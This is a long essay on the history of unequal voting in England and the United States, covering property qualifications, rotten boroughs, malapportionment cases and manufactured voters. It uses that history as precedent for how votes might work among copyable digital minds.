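# Plural voting, malapportionment and one person, one vote as precedents for votes among copyable digital minds

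## What makes votes unequal, and why do copyable minds raise the question again?

"One person, one vote" is the rule that each voter has one vote and that votes carry roughly equal weight across electoral districts. The UN's *General Comment No. 25*, which interprets the right to take part in public affairs, says that "the vote of one elector should be equal to the vote of another." The chapter *Unequal Voting Power* calls the rule perhaps the most widely acknowledged principle in representative democracies. It is fairly new. For centuries, electoral law gave some people more say than others because of what they owned, where they lived or how much schooling they had, and able people defended these schemes.

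Equal voting rests on the assumption that officials can count the voters and that nobody can make more of them to order. Its advocates seldom had reason to state this assumption, but several philosophers have begun to ask what happens to equal voting if digital minds make it false. Digital minds are minds that run on computer hardware and that have, or might have, moral status (a being has moral status if its interests matter for its own sake). A copyable mind is a digital mind that someone can duplicate quickly and cheaply, so that several minds start out with the same character. No AI system has a vote today, so the question is hypothetical, but it reopens an old argument about what a vote belongs to, one with a long practical record.

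### Exclusion, plural voting and malapportionment

The franchise is the legal right to vote, together with the rules for who has it. The simplest way to make votes unequal is a narrow franchise, which leaves some people with no vote. A property qualification, for instance, limits the franchise to people who own, rent or pay tax on enough property.

Plural voting gives some voters more votes than others in the same election. Poorer or less schooled voters still have a vote, but a landowner might cast two or three where a labourer casts one. The inequality is easy to see because the extra votes and the grounds for them are written into the law.

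Malapportionment is harder to see because everyone has one ballot paper, but the districts have seats out of proportion to their populations. If one district has 10,000 voters, another has 100,000, and each has one seat, a vote in the small district counts for ten times as much. Ten districts of the smaller size would elect ten members, while the same number of voters in the large district would elect one.

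Real gaps have been smaller than that but still wide. In *Wesberry v. Sanders* (1964), the U.S. Supreme Court considered Georgia's ten congressional districts, drawn under a 1931 state law. By the 1960 census, the Fifth District, around Atlanta, had 823,680 people and the Ninth had 272,154, yet each elected one member of Congress. Residents of the Ninth therefore had about three times as much representation per person as residents of the Fifth, although Georgia had no law granting them more on the grounds that they deserved it.

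A little arithmetic puts all of this on one scale. Suppose a person casts *v* votes in a district that elects *s* members, and that the whole district casts *n* votes. That person's share of the representation is

*w* = *v* × *s* / *n*

Exclusion sets *v* at zero. Plural voting lets *v* differ between neighbours, and malapportionment lets *s*/*n* differ between districts. These effects multiply, so someone with two of the 10,000 votes in a one-seat district has twenty times the weight of someone with one of the 100,000 votes in another.

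Lawyers have noticed that these are versions of the same thing. In *Reynolds v. Sims* (1964), the U.S. Supreme Court likened unequal districts to a law that multiplied the votes of citizens in one part of a state by two, five or ten, which is plural voting based on where people live. The opinion also tied malapportionment to exclusion, holding that a state can deny the right of suffrage by diluting a person's vote just as effectively as by forbidding them to cast it. A Kansas court repeated that passage in *Harris v. Anderson*. The Supreme Court required districts to be equal "as nearly as practicable" and said expressly that it did not require mechanical exactness.

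The Venice Commission (2017), the Council of Europe's advisory body on constitutional law, calls the main international standard for drawing districts "equal voting power", meaning an even distribution of seats. In the theory of voting, the term has a narrower meaning, the chance that a vote changes the result, which need not match the vote's weight. This report uses the narrower meaning from here on. *Unequal Voting Power* measures equality by the number of either persons or voters per representative, and the two measures give different answers where one district has many more children or foreigners than another.

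### Buying an election without breaking the rule

Software is easy to copy exactly, and Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom base much of their discussion of politics on that fact in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2020). They point out that a human birth takes nine months and produces a baby, whereas a computer can produce a mature digital mind at once. Given enough hardware, a digital population could grow exponentially, and demographic changes that take humans several centuries could happen within a fraction of one lifetime.

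The number of digital minds would cause trouble even if everybody behaved well. Shulman and Bostrom observe that if prolific digital minds became an enormous supermajority of the population, democratic principles would entitle them to political control, including control over transfer payments and the system of property rights. Human majorities also change when one part of a population grows faster than another, but usually slowly enough for institutions and loyalties to change with them.

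A different danger is that people could buy votes by paying for copies of themselves. The two philosophers illustrate this by supposing that human beings could spawn any number of exact duplicates. They write that one would expect constitutional changes to stop contests from being decided by who could afford to create the most "voting-clones", and they suggest one such change, that the creator share a vote with the copies. If people would object to human voting-clones, then the objection cannot come from a prejudice against digital minds.

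The formula for *w* shows why the old remedies do not solve the problem of copied voters. Suppose a one-seat district has 100,000 human voters, of whom 50,500 support one candidate and 49,500 the other. A backer of the losing candidate creates 1,001 copies of a loyal mind, and the law gives each copy a vote. That candidate now wins by 50,501 to 50,500. All 101,001 voters have the same weight, nobody voted twice, and no qualified voter was excluded. If the extra population made the district too large, officials could redraw it, but the copies would still vote somewhere. One person, one vote requires voters to have equal weight but does not limit who can create them, which mattered little when every voter came from a human birth.

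Copying would win the seat only if the 1,001 copies voted as their maker wished. *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman, 2023), a later statement of the problem, makes this condition explicit. It proposes that once minds that "reliably support any cause" can be mass-produced, society must either modify one-person-one-vote democracy or regulate the creation of such minds. Bostrom and Shulman say they are not ready to endorse their propositions with confidence. This one seems fairly secure as a conditional, but it depends heavily on the word "reliably". Parents have never been able to count on their children's votes, and they have to wait many years to find out how their children will vote. Copies that began alike but soon disagreed would also be of little use to a maker seeking votes. How long copies would go on agreeing depends on how those minds work, which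 an analysis of voting rules cannot determine.

### Why not simply leave them out?

One response is to give digital minds no vote. Hoel (2026) argues in *Here on the threshold of an AI "rights monster"* that AIs with a right to vote would rapidly outweigh all human votes, because they are clonable in ways that humans are not. He treats this as one of several reasons against AI rights in general. Similarly, legal systems already treat a corporation as a person for purposes such as suing but do not let it vote. One reason, according to *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025), is that votes for corporations could give several votes to the individuals in charge of them, a concern that also applies to copies.

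Denying corporations the vote wrongs nobody, because a corporation has no life of its own to go well or badly. A digital mind might be different. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, imagine Emma, a computer emulation of a whole human brain whose makers train her, copy her and send her out to work. They list disenfranchisement among the wrongs she might suffer. They think it might well be necessary for the company to appoint an officer to speak for her interests, but far from sufficient, because the company could not guarantee her any representation in the much wider social, legal and political systems she would live under. If they are right, denying digital minds the vote would solve the copying problem by bringing back the oldest form of unequal voting, and convenience would not be enough to justify that.

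Eric Schwitzgebel, a philosopher at the University of California, Riverside, describes a case in which both generosity and caution look bad in *The Full Rights Dilemma for A.I. Systems of Debatable Personhood* (2023). He imagines a being he calls a fission-fusion monster, which has a humanlike mind and can divide and merge at will. On Monday it is one individual. On Tuesday it divides into a thousand duplicates, which go about their various tasks, and on Wednesday they recombine into one individual who remembers everything they all did. On Thursday it divides into a thousand again, but this time 200 of the copies go on to lead separate lives and never merge back.

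If each copy has one vote, the being has a thousand votes when polling day is Tuesday and one when it is Wednesday, and it can time its divisions to suit. Schwitzgebel calls this tactical, since the monster could ensure the election of its favourite candidate. If all the copies instead share a single vote, the being gains no votes by dividing. But after Thursday, the 200 who have left to live separate lives hold only a thousandth of a vote each, or a fifth of a vote together. They can stay under-represented or merge back into the others, which Schwitzgebel remarks might resemble a death sentence because it would end their existence as individuals.

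Much depends on whether the copies are still one agent's instruments or have become people with purposes of their own. Giving each copy a vote is most troubling while they act together, and making them share one is most unfair once they pursue separate aims. A copy may change from an instrument into a person over the course of a year, with no obvious day on which the change happened.

### When there is nothing definite to count

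In *Artificial Persons* (2026), Ned Howells-Whitaker and Seth Lazar, philosophers at the University of Pittsburgh and Johns Hopkins University, raise a problem that would remain even if nobody copied minds to gain votes. One person, one vote presupposes, they write, that persons are "relatively discrete and readily countable". For political purposes, a citizen is one individual who persists in one more or less continuous body, and officials have never had to settle philosophical disputes about personal identity before registering voters. An artificial person might split into any number of duplicates, merge with them or with other systems, or restore itself from a saved version. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar find it hard to see any clear answer to how many persons such a system would contain, so they ask how many votes it should have, but they don't propose a number.

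Copies that run separately and never merge look countable enough, at least if officials can inspect the computers, although somebody would still have to decide whether a paused copy or a backup appears on the register. Merging makes the count itself doubtful. Shulman and Bostrom note that even in the easy cases, it is uncertain whether an exact copy is a new person or another instance of the person it was copied from. Giving each copy a vote would be equal suffrage if the copies are separate people, but plural voting if they are all one person, who would then have many votes. No electoral law has had to settle that metaphysical question.

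Howells-Whitaker and Lazar follow the political philosopher John Rawls in defining a person as a being with a sense of justice and a conception of the good. They argue that an AI system could in principle have both capacities without being conscious, and that it would then have a claim to full political enfranchisement. In their view, current systems lack these capacities and so are not persons, and later ones will probably acquire them only if developers deliberately design for it. They report that a dozen US states have nonetheless considered bills since 2022 to deny AI systems legal personhood in advance, and Hoel and Aguirre (2026), in *The Rights Monster*, count at least four states that explicitly prohibit it.

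### What a precedent can show

No election with copyable voters exists to study, but in many elections the law attached votes to something that people could accumulate, divide or hand out. These elections are useful evidence partly because we can use them to test arguments. Giving digital minds a fraction of a vote because they are too numerous, or extra votes because they are better informed, relies on a form of reasoning that people once applied to labourers and graduates. Anyone who rejects the old conclusion has to find a relevant difference between the cases or give up the new one. Shulman and Bostrom recommend a test of this kind, asking whether we could endorse the same measure for non-digital minds in similar circumstances. They suggest that if people could turn garden debris into a baby every few minutes, human societies would surely restrict reproduction, so a comparable limit on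 digital minds need not be discriminatory. They also warn that people once defended the oppression of many human groups with arguments for special privilege that have since been discredited.

Old electoral systems are also good evidence about incentives. They show what landlords, parties and candidates did when the law made an additional voter worth the expense, and this evidence doesn't depend on a theory of personal identity or consciousness.

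A precedent cannot prove that an arrangement is just, because a voting rule may survive or fall with the power of the people it favours, whether or not it is fair. The circumstances may also differ too much. Schwitzgebel compares human ethics to a physics worked out for middle-sized objects at everyday speeds, which might fail badly at other scales. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar draw on G. A. Cohen's argument that principles which depend on facts rest on deeper principles which do not. When the facts change, the dependent principle may lapse while the deeper one stays in force. Even if one person, one vote is the way to treat people as equals when nobody can copy them, its record among such people cannot establish that it is also the way to treat copies as equals. Splitting up a field to gain votes is also an imperfect parallel to copying a mind, because a law that cancels the extra votes does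 no wrong to the field but may well wrong the copies.

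## How did property and place decide who was represented before equal voting?

For about four centuries, English law let a man vote for his county if he held a freehold there, and towns sent members to Parliament because a medieval king or sheriff had once called on them to do so. Nobody seems to have worked out a theory of representation first. Theories defending the system came later, when critics began to ask why a field, or in some cases a ruin, should matter more than a labourer, and those theories persuaded able people for a long time.

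### Forty shillings a year

A statute of 1406 required everyone present at the county court to take part in choosing the county's members of Parliament, whether or not the sheriff had summoned them. A statute of 1430 (dated by some collections to 1429, when the Parliament that passed it first met) limited the vote to people who lived in the county and had a freehold there worth at least forty shillings (£2) a year, after any charges on the land. A freehold was land held for life at least, rather than for a term of years or at a lord's pleasure. According to the statute's preamble, translated in *Statutes (1399-1483)*, too many people had been taking part in elections, most of them "of little substance or of no worth", and each claimed the same voice as the worthiest knights and squires.

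The lawmakers said that they feared riots and feuds. *Parliamentary Elections in the reign of Henry VI* (Kleineke, 2021) treats this as the ostensible reason. The rule also caused some disorder, because the sheriff now had to find out which members of a shouting crowd were entitled to vote. He could make each man swear to his income, though Kleineke thinks we can only guess how practical this was. The leading families seem often to have settled the result beforehand. In 1453 the sheriff of Berkshire held the election where he lived instead of in the usual town, at what Kleineke suspects was a dinner party, and returned his own inexperienced son with the seals of just eleven other men.

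Parliament never adjusted the forty shillings (£2) for inflation. In *Commentaries on the Laws of England* (1765), the jurist William Blackstone wrote that when Parliament set the figure, forty shillings a year would buy an industrious man all the necessaries of life and make him independent if he chose. He reckoned that the equivalent was £12 a year under Queen Anne and £20 in his own day. By his estimate, the test had come to admit men with a tenth of the real income it originally required.

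The meaning of "freehold" also widened, and by the early eighteenth century it covered leases for lives, annuities and even church livings, according to the University of Warwick's *Elections and Voting Behaviour in the First Age of Party*. The historian Geoffrey Holmes estimated that 340,000 people in England and Wales could vote by 1715, or about one adult man in four. Parliament had never voted to widen the franchise, and Warwick's account attributes the growth to inflation and the deliberate creation of extra voters.

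Under the forty-shilling rule, a man who just qualified to vote had the same voice in his county as a man with £10,000 a year, whereas Prussia's later tax classes gave more weight to voters who paid more tax. The rich could still gain an advantage by owning property in several places. Blackstone observed that the richest man had only one vote in any one place, but could probably vote in several if his property was scattered, and so had "many representatives". He counted this among the merits of the constitution.

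### Ireton, Rainsborough and a stake in the country

The best-known argument about the forty-shilling rule took place at Putney, near London, in autumn 1647. The New Model Army had defeated Charles I in the civil war, and its officers met soldiers and civilian radicals to discuss a draft constitution, the *Agreement of the People*. Its first article asked for seats in proportion to the number of inhabitants. Commissary-General Henry Ireton suspected that this meant a vote for every inhabitant. Hanover College's *The Putney Debates, 1647* records that a speaker named Petty answered that all inhabitants who had not lost their birthright should have an equal voice. Colonel Thomas Rainsborough said that "the poorest he that is in England" had a life to live just as the greatest had, and that no man strictly owed obedience to a government unless he had had a voice in putting himself under it.

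Ireton replied that nobody had a right to choose lawmakers without a "permanent fixed interest in this kingdom". He meant land, or the freedom to trade in a chartered town, because the owner could not take them elsewhere. He was implicitly contrasting such owners with people who could leave and take what they had with them.

Ireton argued that having to obey a law is not enough to give somebody a share in making it. A foreigner who settles in England must obey English law, but does not gain a vote by arriving. Ireton allowed that a man born in England had a right to its air, to a place to live and to the use of its highways, but he denied that birth gave anyone a share in the power to dispose of all the land in the country.

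Ireton also feared that if a man could claim a vote by natural right, whatever the constitution said, he could by the same right claim any food, drink or clothing he needed. Colonel Rich said that people without a permanent interest outnumbered the rest by five to one, and that such a majority might peacefully pass a law for "an equality of goods and estate".

Petty thought this was backwards. He argued that people had set up governments to preserve their property, and had chosen representatives only because there were too many of them to speak for themselves, so giving every man a vote would protect property. Rainsborough denied that only landowners had a stake in the country. He said that many men had spent their estates fighting for Parliament, and that a man whose income fell below forty shillings lost his vote as well as his livelihood, though he still had to live under the laws and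 might lose his life under them. John Wildman, who had written the *Agreement*, complained that the other side was predicting consequences when it should have been asking what was just.

An officer named Cowling pointed out that the test no longer worked as intended. He said that forty shillings at the time of the statute had been worth more than £40 in 1647. Blackstone calculated a much smaller fall in the value of money over a longer period, so Cowling was probably exaggerating. Cowling also mentioned a tanner in Staines worth £3,000 and another in Reading worth three horseskins, apparently to show that wealth no longer determined who could vote.

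Ireton's point about foreigners was a good one, because the principle that government needs the consent of the people does not settle who the people are. But it does not show that landless Englishmen should be excluded. A visitor could go home, whereas a landless labourer born in Kent usually had nowhere else to go, and in that sense his interest in England was as permanent as any freeholder's. Rich's warning was on the whole a poor forecast, since later electorates in which most voters had no land seldom voted to divide estates equally.

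### People with "no will of their own"

The other main defence of the property qualification was that poor people would not vote independently. According to Blackstone, the true reason for the test was to exclude people whose position was so low that others thought them "to have no will of their own". They would sell their votes, or cast them as a master or landlord directed. If a landlord has twenty servants who all vote as he tells them, he in effect casts twenty-one votes, while his independent neighbour casts one. Blackstone could therefore argue that exclusion made the remaining voters more equal, putting them "more thoroughly upon a level with each other".

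Alexander Hamilton quoted the passage for American readers in *The Farmer Refuted*. Some radicals had already accepted the reasoning. In the fuller text of the Putney debates, Liberty Fund's *1647*, Petty agrees to deny the vote to apprentices, servants and people living on alms because they "depend upon the will of other men", though he had earlier asked for an equal voice for every inhabitant who had not lost his birthright. Servants, he says, "are included in their masters". Lieutenant-Colonel Reade saw voluntary servitude as the only reason to exclude any native of the country.

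The two defences of the property qualification are in tension. Rich feared that servants would vote against their masters' interests, while Blackstone feared that they would vote as their masters wished. Each could be right about some servants, but anyone who used both arguments, as Ireton did at Putney, had to suppose that the poor were both too rebellious and too obedient to have the vote.

Blackstone acknowledged that if every man would probably vote freely, then every member of the community, "however poor", should have a vote. Reformers could accept this and still object that the law drew the line in the wrong place. Many manufacturers with large amounts of capital, and many men who had built valuable houses on leased land, had no vote, though they were surely rich enough to have a will of their own.

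Reformers could also try to make voters independent by keeping their votes secret. If nobody can find out how a servant voted, his master cannot punish him for it, and a vote buyer cannot tell whether he got what he paid for. Campaigners for the secret ballot made this case for decades. *Mapping the State* (2024), Martin Spychal's study of the English electoral map, records how MPs voted on it. Among members for English boroughs who voted on the question, support rose from 40 per cent in 1833 to 58 per cent in 1854, then slipped to 51 per cent in 1866. Among members for the counties that Parliament had divided in two in 1832, it fell from 26 per cent in 1833 to 7 per cent in 1866. By the 1860s even some advanced Liberals thought of voting as a public act that the voter's neighbours ought to be able to see. Parliament introduced the secret ballot in 1872.

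Historians disagree about how dependent the voters had been. Warwick contrasts Namier, who thought they could seldom choose freely, with Speck, who thought freeholders made up their own minds and tenants voted with their landlords out of common interest rather than fear. The case for dependence is stronger for the tenants-at-will who gained the vote in 1832, because they had no lease to protect them and typically voted as their landlords instructed. A secret ballot could protect a tenant who disagreed with his landlord, but it made no difference to one who agreed or willingly deferred. It is hard to say, though, that such a man had no will of his own.

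### The end of the property tests

The American colonies also had property tests. In eighteenth-century Virginia, a man could vote if he had fifty acres of vacant land, or twenty-five cultivated acres with a house twelve feet square. The states began to drop these tests from about 1790, and by 1840 only North Carolina, Rhode Island and Virginia still had one. Rhode Island's test provoked an armed revolt, the Dorr Rebellion. North Carolina abolished the last property test in 1856, although a few states still required voters to pay tax. In the same period that they extended the vote to white men without land, several states took it away from women or free African Americans.

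Britain took longer. Parliament loosened the property qualification in 1832, 1867 and 1884, but it did not give the vote to all adult men until 1918, or to women on the same terms until 1928. The qualification therefore outlasted open voting by nearly half a century. If fear of dependent voters had been the main reason for it, the secret ballot should have ended it much sooner.

In the United States, wealth still restricted voting through the poll tax, a flat charge that some states made a condition of voting. By 1966 a constitutional amendment had banned it in federal elections, and only Alabama, Mississippi, Texas and Virginia still used it for state elections. Virginia charged $1.50 a year, and voters had to pay for the previous three years at least six months before polling day. In *Harper v. Virginia Board of Elections* (1966), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down Virginia's tax and overruled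 its own 1937 decision. Justice William Douglas wrote for the majority that wealth, like race, was "not germane to one's ability to participate intelligently in the electoral process." Drawing on *Reynolds v. Sims*, he reasoned that if a state may not dilute a vote because of the voter's economic status, it may not withhold the vote for that reason either. He distinguished literacy tests, which the Court had upheld in principle, because literacy has some relation to using a ballot intelligently.

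Three justices dissented, making the last serious defense of the old argument in American law. Hugo Black disliked the poll tax but thought a state could rationally believe that people who paid it would take more interest in the state's welfare. John Marshall Harlan, joined by Potter Stewart, wrote that Americans had probably accepted through most of their history that people with some property have a deeper stake in community affairs and are more responsible. He conceded that such views "ring hollow on most contemporary ears."

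Black also complained that the majority had given no reason to think the belief about taxpayers false, and he had a point. Douglas wrote about whether poor people can vote intelligently, but the stake argument is about whether they have enough reason to vote responsibly, so the Court ruled it out without really answering it. Rainsborough's reply, that anybody who has to live under the laws already has a stake in them, is better. Douglas also quoted an earlier finding that the Virginia tax came from "a desire to disenfranchise the Negro", though he did not rest the decision on that.

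### Seats for empty places

Ireton would not give up the property qualification, but he told the radicals at Putney that he would fight for a more equal distribution of seats. He saw a problem with allotting seats by the number of inhabitants, which "will change every day". He preferred to use each county's share of taxes, which he thought a more certain rule. Neither method won lasting acceptance, and the medieval distribution of seats survived into the nineteenth century.

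Blackstone traced the poor distribution of seats to the way the Crown summoned members. It first summoned them from the most flourishing towns, and as trade moved it added new towns but kept summoning members from the deserted ones. A few boroughs asked to be excused because they had to pay each member two shillings a day, but boroughs had less reason to ask as seats became more valuable.

By 1831 the House of Commons had 658 members, of whom 402 sat for English boroughs, according to *Mapping the State*. Old Sarum was an almost deserted hill in Wiltshire. Dunwich, a port that had lost much of its land to the sea, had 32 voters, and Gatton in Surrey had seven. Each of these rotten boroughs elected two members. Manchester, Birmingham and Leeds elected none of their own, although a resident with a freehold could vote in the surrounding county's elections. History Home, a teaching site, puts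 Manchester's 1831 population at about a quarter of a million.

We can compare the weight of electors in Gatton and Yorkshire with the formula *w* = *v* × *s* / *n* if we assume that every elector turned out and count each as casting one vote. Gatton's seven electors shared two members, so each had 2/7 of a member. Yorkshire's electors, about 20,000 of them, shared four members, so each had 4/20,000. An elector in Gatton had more than 1,400 times the weight of one in Yorkshire, a far wider gap than the one between Georgia's districts in *Wesberry v. Sanders*.

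These places were useful to rich men partly because in 41 English boroughs the right to vote went with particular plots of land, called burgages. A man who bought most of the plots controlled most of the votes, since he could install tenants he trusted or transfer the plots to friends at election time. Old Sarum had thirteen plots, and its owner usually thought half a dozen voters were enough. Owners could also split their plots to create more votes. ECPPEC's *An introduction to how many people could, and did, vote*, from a research project on eighteenth-century elections, reports that the electorate of Pontefract went from about 130 in 1700 to over 250 in 1715 and back to 130 by 1774. Nineteen other boroughs let only members of the town corporation vote, so a patron had very few people to win over.

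T. H. B. Oldfield, who wrote a history of the boroughs in the early nineteenth century, estimated that fewer than 180 patrons chose about 370 of the 514 members for England and Wales. A patron expected his member to vote as ordered and could replace him at the next election if he refused. The property qualification was supposed to stop people without a will of their own from voting, but patronage put some members in the House of Commons who were themselves under another person's control.

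### Virtual representation

Defenders of the old electoral map argued that a town did not need its own members of Parliament to be represented, because each member acted for the whole nation and not just for the place that elected him. *Mapping the State* finds this idea in the seventeenth-century writer Algernon Sidney, and shows how politicians revived it after the Stamp Act of 1765 taxed the American colonists, who objected that they had elected nobody to Parliament. Supporters of the tax answered that members had such varied property, occupations and connections that every place and economic interest had somebody in the Commons to speak for it. They called this "virtual representation".

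This claim had some basis in England. The historian Paul Langford found that most of the population lived within a few miles of property belonging to an MP, and that MPs with land or business in unrepresented towns did look after those towns' affairs. The historian Gerrit Judd connected 897 of the 5,034 men who sat between 1734 and 1832 with commerce of some kind, and their share of the House rose from one in nine before 1761 to one in four by 1832. The claim was much weaker for America, because few MPs had any visible link with the colonies. An MP who owned land in England would have to pay any tax he voted to put on it, but he would not pay the stamp tax on paper bought by a printer in Boston.

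Robert Inglis, who sat for Oxford University, gave one of the fullest statements of the theory in March 1831. He argued that the system's "absence of symmetry" had produced the most complete representation of the people's interests in any country's history. The interests he listed included land, the professions, the Crown, the nobility, "the lower classes", the colonies and the national debt. Because he counted interests rather than people, the size of Manchester hardly mattered to his argument as long as somebody in the House understood manufacturing.

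The people of Manchester could not vote out a member from elsewhere who spoke badly for them. Some evidence also suggests that such members had been a poor substitute for their own. *Mapping the State* compares how members voted once the new boroughs had seats. In 1834, 83 per cent of the new boroughs' members who voted on the corn laws, which taxed imported grain, supported reform. Only 17 per cent of members for the divided counties did so, and 16 per cent of those for small old boroughs that Parliament had enlarged with nearby parishes. The comparison is rough, because the new boroughs also had a new electorate, but it is hard to believe that the old House had voted on the corn laws as the manufacturing towns would have wished.

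### What the 1832 Reform Act did

The Reform Act redistributed seats in England and Wales as follows.

| Change | Seats |
|---|---|
| 56 boroughs lost all their members | −111 |
| 30 boroughs lost one of their two members | −30 |
| Weymouth and Melcombe Regis went from four members to two | −2 |
| 22 towns gained two members each, and 21 gained one | +65 |
| Counties gained members | +65 |
| Net change | −13 |

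The other thirteen seats went to Scotland and Ireland, so the House stayed the same size. Old Sarum, Gatton and Dunwich lost their seats, and Manchester, Birmingham and Leeds each got two members.

In the boroughs, the Act gave the vote to men who occupied a building worth £10 a year in rent. Most existing borough voters kept their rights for life if they lived in the borough. In the counties, forty-shilling freeholders kept the vote, and the Act extended it to some leaseholders, copyholders (who held land by the custom of a manor) and tenants paying at least £50 a year. The Act also specified that voters were to be male, whereas custom had previously kept nearly all women from voting.

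The Open University's *Parliamentary reform* puts the electorate of England and Wales at around 366,000 before the Reform Act and 650,000 after it, or about 18 per cent of adult men. The first figure is uncertain because the Act created the first register of voters. If it is roughly right, the electorate had scarcely grown since 1715, when Holmes put it at 340,000. Over a similar period, ECPPEC reports, England's population rose from 4.9 million in 1690 to 11.5 million by 1820. Inflation had made it easier for freeholders to qualify, but it did not help the growing number of people without a freehold. Even after the Act, a smaller proportion of men could vote than in 1715, by Holmes's estimate.

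The number of people who actually voted rose much more. In England and Wales, 74,638 people voted in 1831 and 390,700 in 1832, according to figures from the historian D. Beales reproduced by the University of Warwick. Before the Act, many boroughs rarely held contested elections, so the right to vote often meant very little.

The same £10 test enfranchised different shares of men in different places because rents differed. Spychal (2026), in *How many people could vote in the UK after the 1832 Reform Act?*, uses a new dataset to show that by 1847 the test had enfranchised at most 9 per cent of adult men in Stoke and 25 per cent in Lambeth, in London. Across the United Kingdom, at most 16.6 per cent of adult men were on the register that year, with 20.8 per cent in England and 7.5 per cent in Ireland. Contemporaries thought that about a tenth of those on the register could vote in more than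 one constituency, so the true figures were a little lower.

### Why the old map lasted so long

Malapportionment of this kind gets worse without anyone acting, because the number of seats in each place, *s*, stays fixed while people move and *n* changes. Correcting it takes a deliberate decision, which in Britain fell to a Parliament elected under the old map. A member for a rotten borough who supported reform was voting to abolish his own seat, or his patron's.

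Parliament repeatedly resisted electoral reform before 1832. In 1783 William Pitt the Younger unsuccessfully proposed adding up to a hundred county members. In 1793 Charles Grey asked only for an inquiry, and the Commons refused by almost 200 votes. In 1820 Lord John Russell proposed transferring two seats from the corrupt Cornish borough of Grampound to Leeds, but the Lords insisted that they go to the county of Yorkshire instead. In March 1831 the Reform Bill passed its second reading by one vote, with a then-record 608 members present. At the general election that followed, its opponents won few seats outside the rotten boroughs. The Lords gave way only after the king had agreed to create enough new peers to outvote them. Historians still argue about why Parliament yielded when it did.

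The Act left the cause of the problem in place because it replaced one fixed map with another and contained no rule for revising it as people moved. To save some of the smaller boroughs, Parliament extended their boundaries into the surrounding parishes until they contained 300 householders who met the £10 test. Spychal finds that some constituencies had only about 300 voters after the reform, while others had more than 20,000. Any further change again needed the votes of members for the places that stood to lose from it.

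## What happened when people could manufacture qualified voters?

Under the forty-shilling rule, a rich man who wanted more votes in his county needed other people to qualify, and he could make them qualify by giving them property. An estate worth £100 a year carried one vote if one man owned it, but fifty if he split it into forty-shilling pieces and gave them to fifty men who would vote as he wished. This was vote manufacture, which means creating extra qualified voters by dividing or handing out whatever the law attaches the vote to.

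### Faggot votes

A landlord chose a field, a cottage or a yearly charge on his rents worth forty shillings. A lawyer drew up a deed granting it for life to a tenant, servant or friend, which made that man a freeholder. A private agreement obliged him to return the property after the election. On polling day he said where his freehold was, swore to its value if a candidate insisted, and voted as his landlord wished. This cost the landlord little more than the lawyer's fee. People called these "faggot votes", probably after an army term for men hired to fill gaps in the ranks at an inspection.

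In its 1695–6 session, Parliament tried to stop the practice with section VI of *An Act for the further regulating Elections of Members*. The section voided any conveyance of houses or land made "in order to multiply Voices", or to split an interest among several people so that they could vote. It allowed "noe more than one single Voice" for any one house. If a property was in trust or under mortgage, the vote went to whoever had possession or received the rents, so a man who held only the paper title could not use it to vote.

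Other sections of the Act made voters easier to check. Clerks had to record each freeholder's name and the location of his freehold, and anyone could buy a copy of the poll for a reasonable charge. An official who wilfully broke these rules owed £500 to each person he had wronged. A losing candidate could therefore search the list for freeholders whom nobody in the parish knew.

Section VI had two weaknesses. First, somebody had to prove why the landlord had made the deed, and the oath did not help because it covered only the value of the freehold and whether the man had already voted. Second, cancelling the deed gave the landlord back land he had already arranged to recover.

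An Act of 1711–12 addressed the second weakness by cancelling the private agreement but letting the deed stand, so a servant who had received a field for polling day could keep it for life. A landlord who created faggot voters this way now risked losing his land to them. The Act also set a £40 penalty for making such a deed or voting on the basis of it. By 1765, according to Blackstone, a voter also had to have held his freehold for twelve months before the election, unless he had acquired it by inheritance, marriage or appointment to an office, and the property had to have been assessed for land tax. These tests were easier to apply than a test of motive. Ireland's parliament passed its own Act in 1715. Its title, as recorded in the Ulster Historical Foundation's entry *An Act for the more effectual preventing Fraudulent Conveyances*, closely follows the English one.

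Nobody kept a count of faggot votes, so the evidence on whether these laws worked is indirect, but most of it suggests they worked poorly. Pontefract's burgage electorate grew after 1700, when Parliament had supposedly already made splitting useless. The House of Commons judged disputed elections itself, and until 1770 it tended to do so on party lines, so a faggot voter on the stronger side had little to fear. The waiting period probably made it harder to create voters in the last weeks before a poll, but a landlord who planned ahead could satisfy it.

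The laws also did nothing about real transfers. In the 1840s the Anti-Corn Law League urged its supporters to buy forty-shilling freeholds in county seats it hoped to win. The buyers paid for the land and kept it, and the courts accepted that a genuine purchase was valid even if the buyer mainly wanted a vote. It is hard to object to these purchases without objecting to the rule that let people gain a vote by buying land. Parliament was still legislating against faggot votes in 1884, when it restricted voting by joint owners and by people who owned only a charge on somebody else's rents.

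In Ireland, landlords could make freeholders by granting tenants leases that ran for somebody's lifetime. These were usually genuine leases to working farmers, whom the landlord expected to vote with him. Parliament ended this in 1829 by raising the county qualification from forty shillings to £10, after many of the tenants had begun to vote against their landlords. The Irish county electorate fell from about 216,000 to about 37,000. This was by far the most effective of the measures, but it worked by taking the vote from poor men in general, including those who had defied their landlords.

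### Freemen made to order

In many boroughs, freemen of the town could vote. Some men became freemen as the sons of freemen or by serving an apprenticeship, but the corporation could often admit others as an honour. That made voters even easier to create than in the counties, because nobody had to give up any land. At Durham in 1761, the corporation admitted about 200 honorary freemen after a seat fell vacant, and the candidate they supported won. The Commons later gave the seat to his opponent.

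In the preamble to the *Freeman (Admission) Act 1763*, Parliament complained of "great Abuses" in making freemen in order to influence elections. From 1 May 1763, a man who claimed a vote only as a freeman had to have been admitted at least twelve calendar months before the first day of the election. If he voted too soon, his vote was void and he owed £100 to whoever sued him. An official who deliberately backdated an admission faced a £500 penalty. The Act covered England, Wales and Berwick-upon-Tweed.

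The waiting period did not apply to men entitled to their freedom by birth, marriage or "servitude", meaning apprenticeship. Parliament could leave these routes open because they were slow. A corporation could not raise sons or train apprentices fast enough to gain 200 extra voters within a month. The assumption that new voters take a long time to produce would fail for minds that somebody can copy in an afternoon.

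The Act made it risky to create freemen for a by-election, since a member's death is hard to predict a year ahead. General elections were easier to plan for, because the law required one at least every seven years. In 1769 the corporation of Bedford, which wanted to escape the influence of the Duke of Bedford, admitted about 500 honorary freemen, many from outside the town. By the general election of 1774, they had all been freemen long enough to vote.

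### Scottish voters without land

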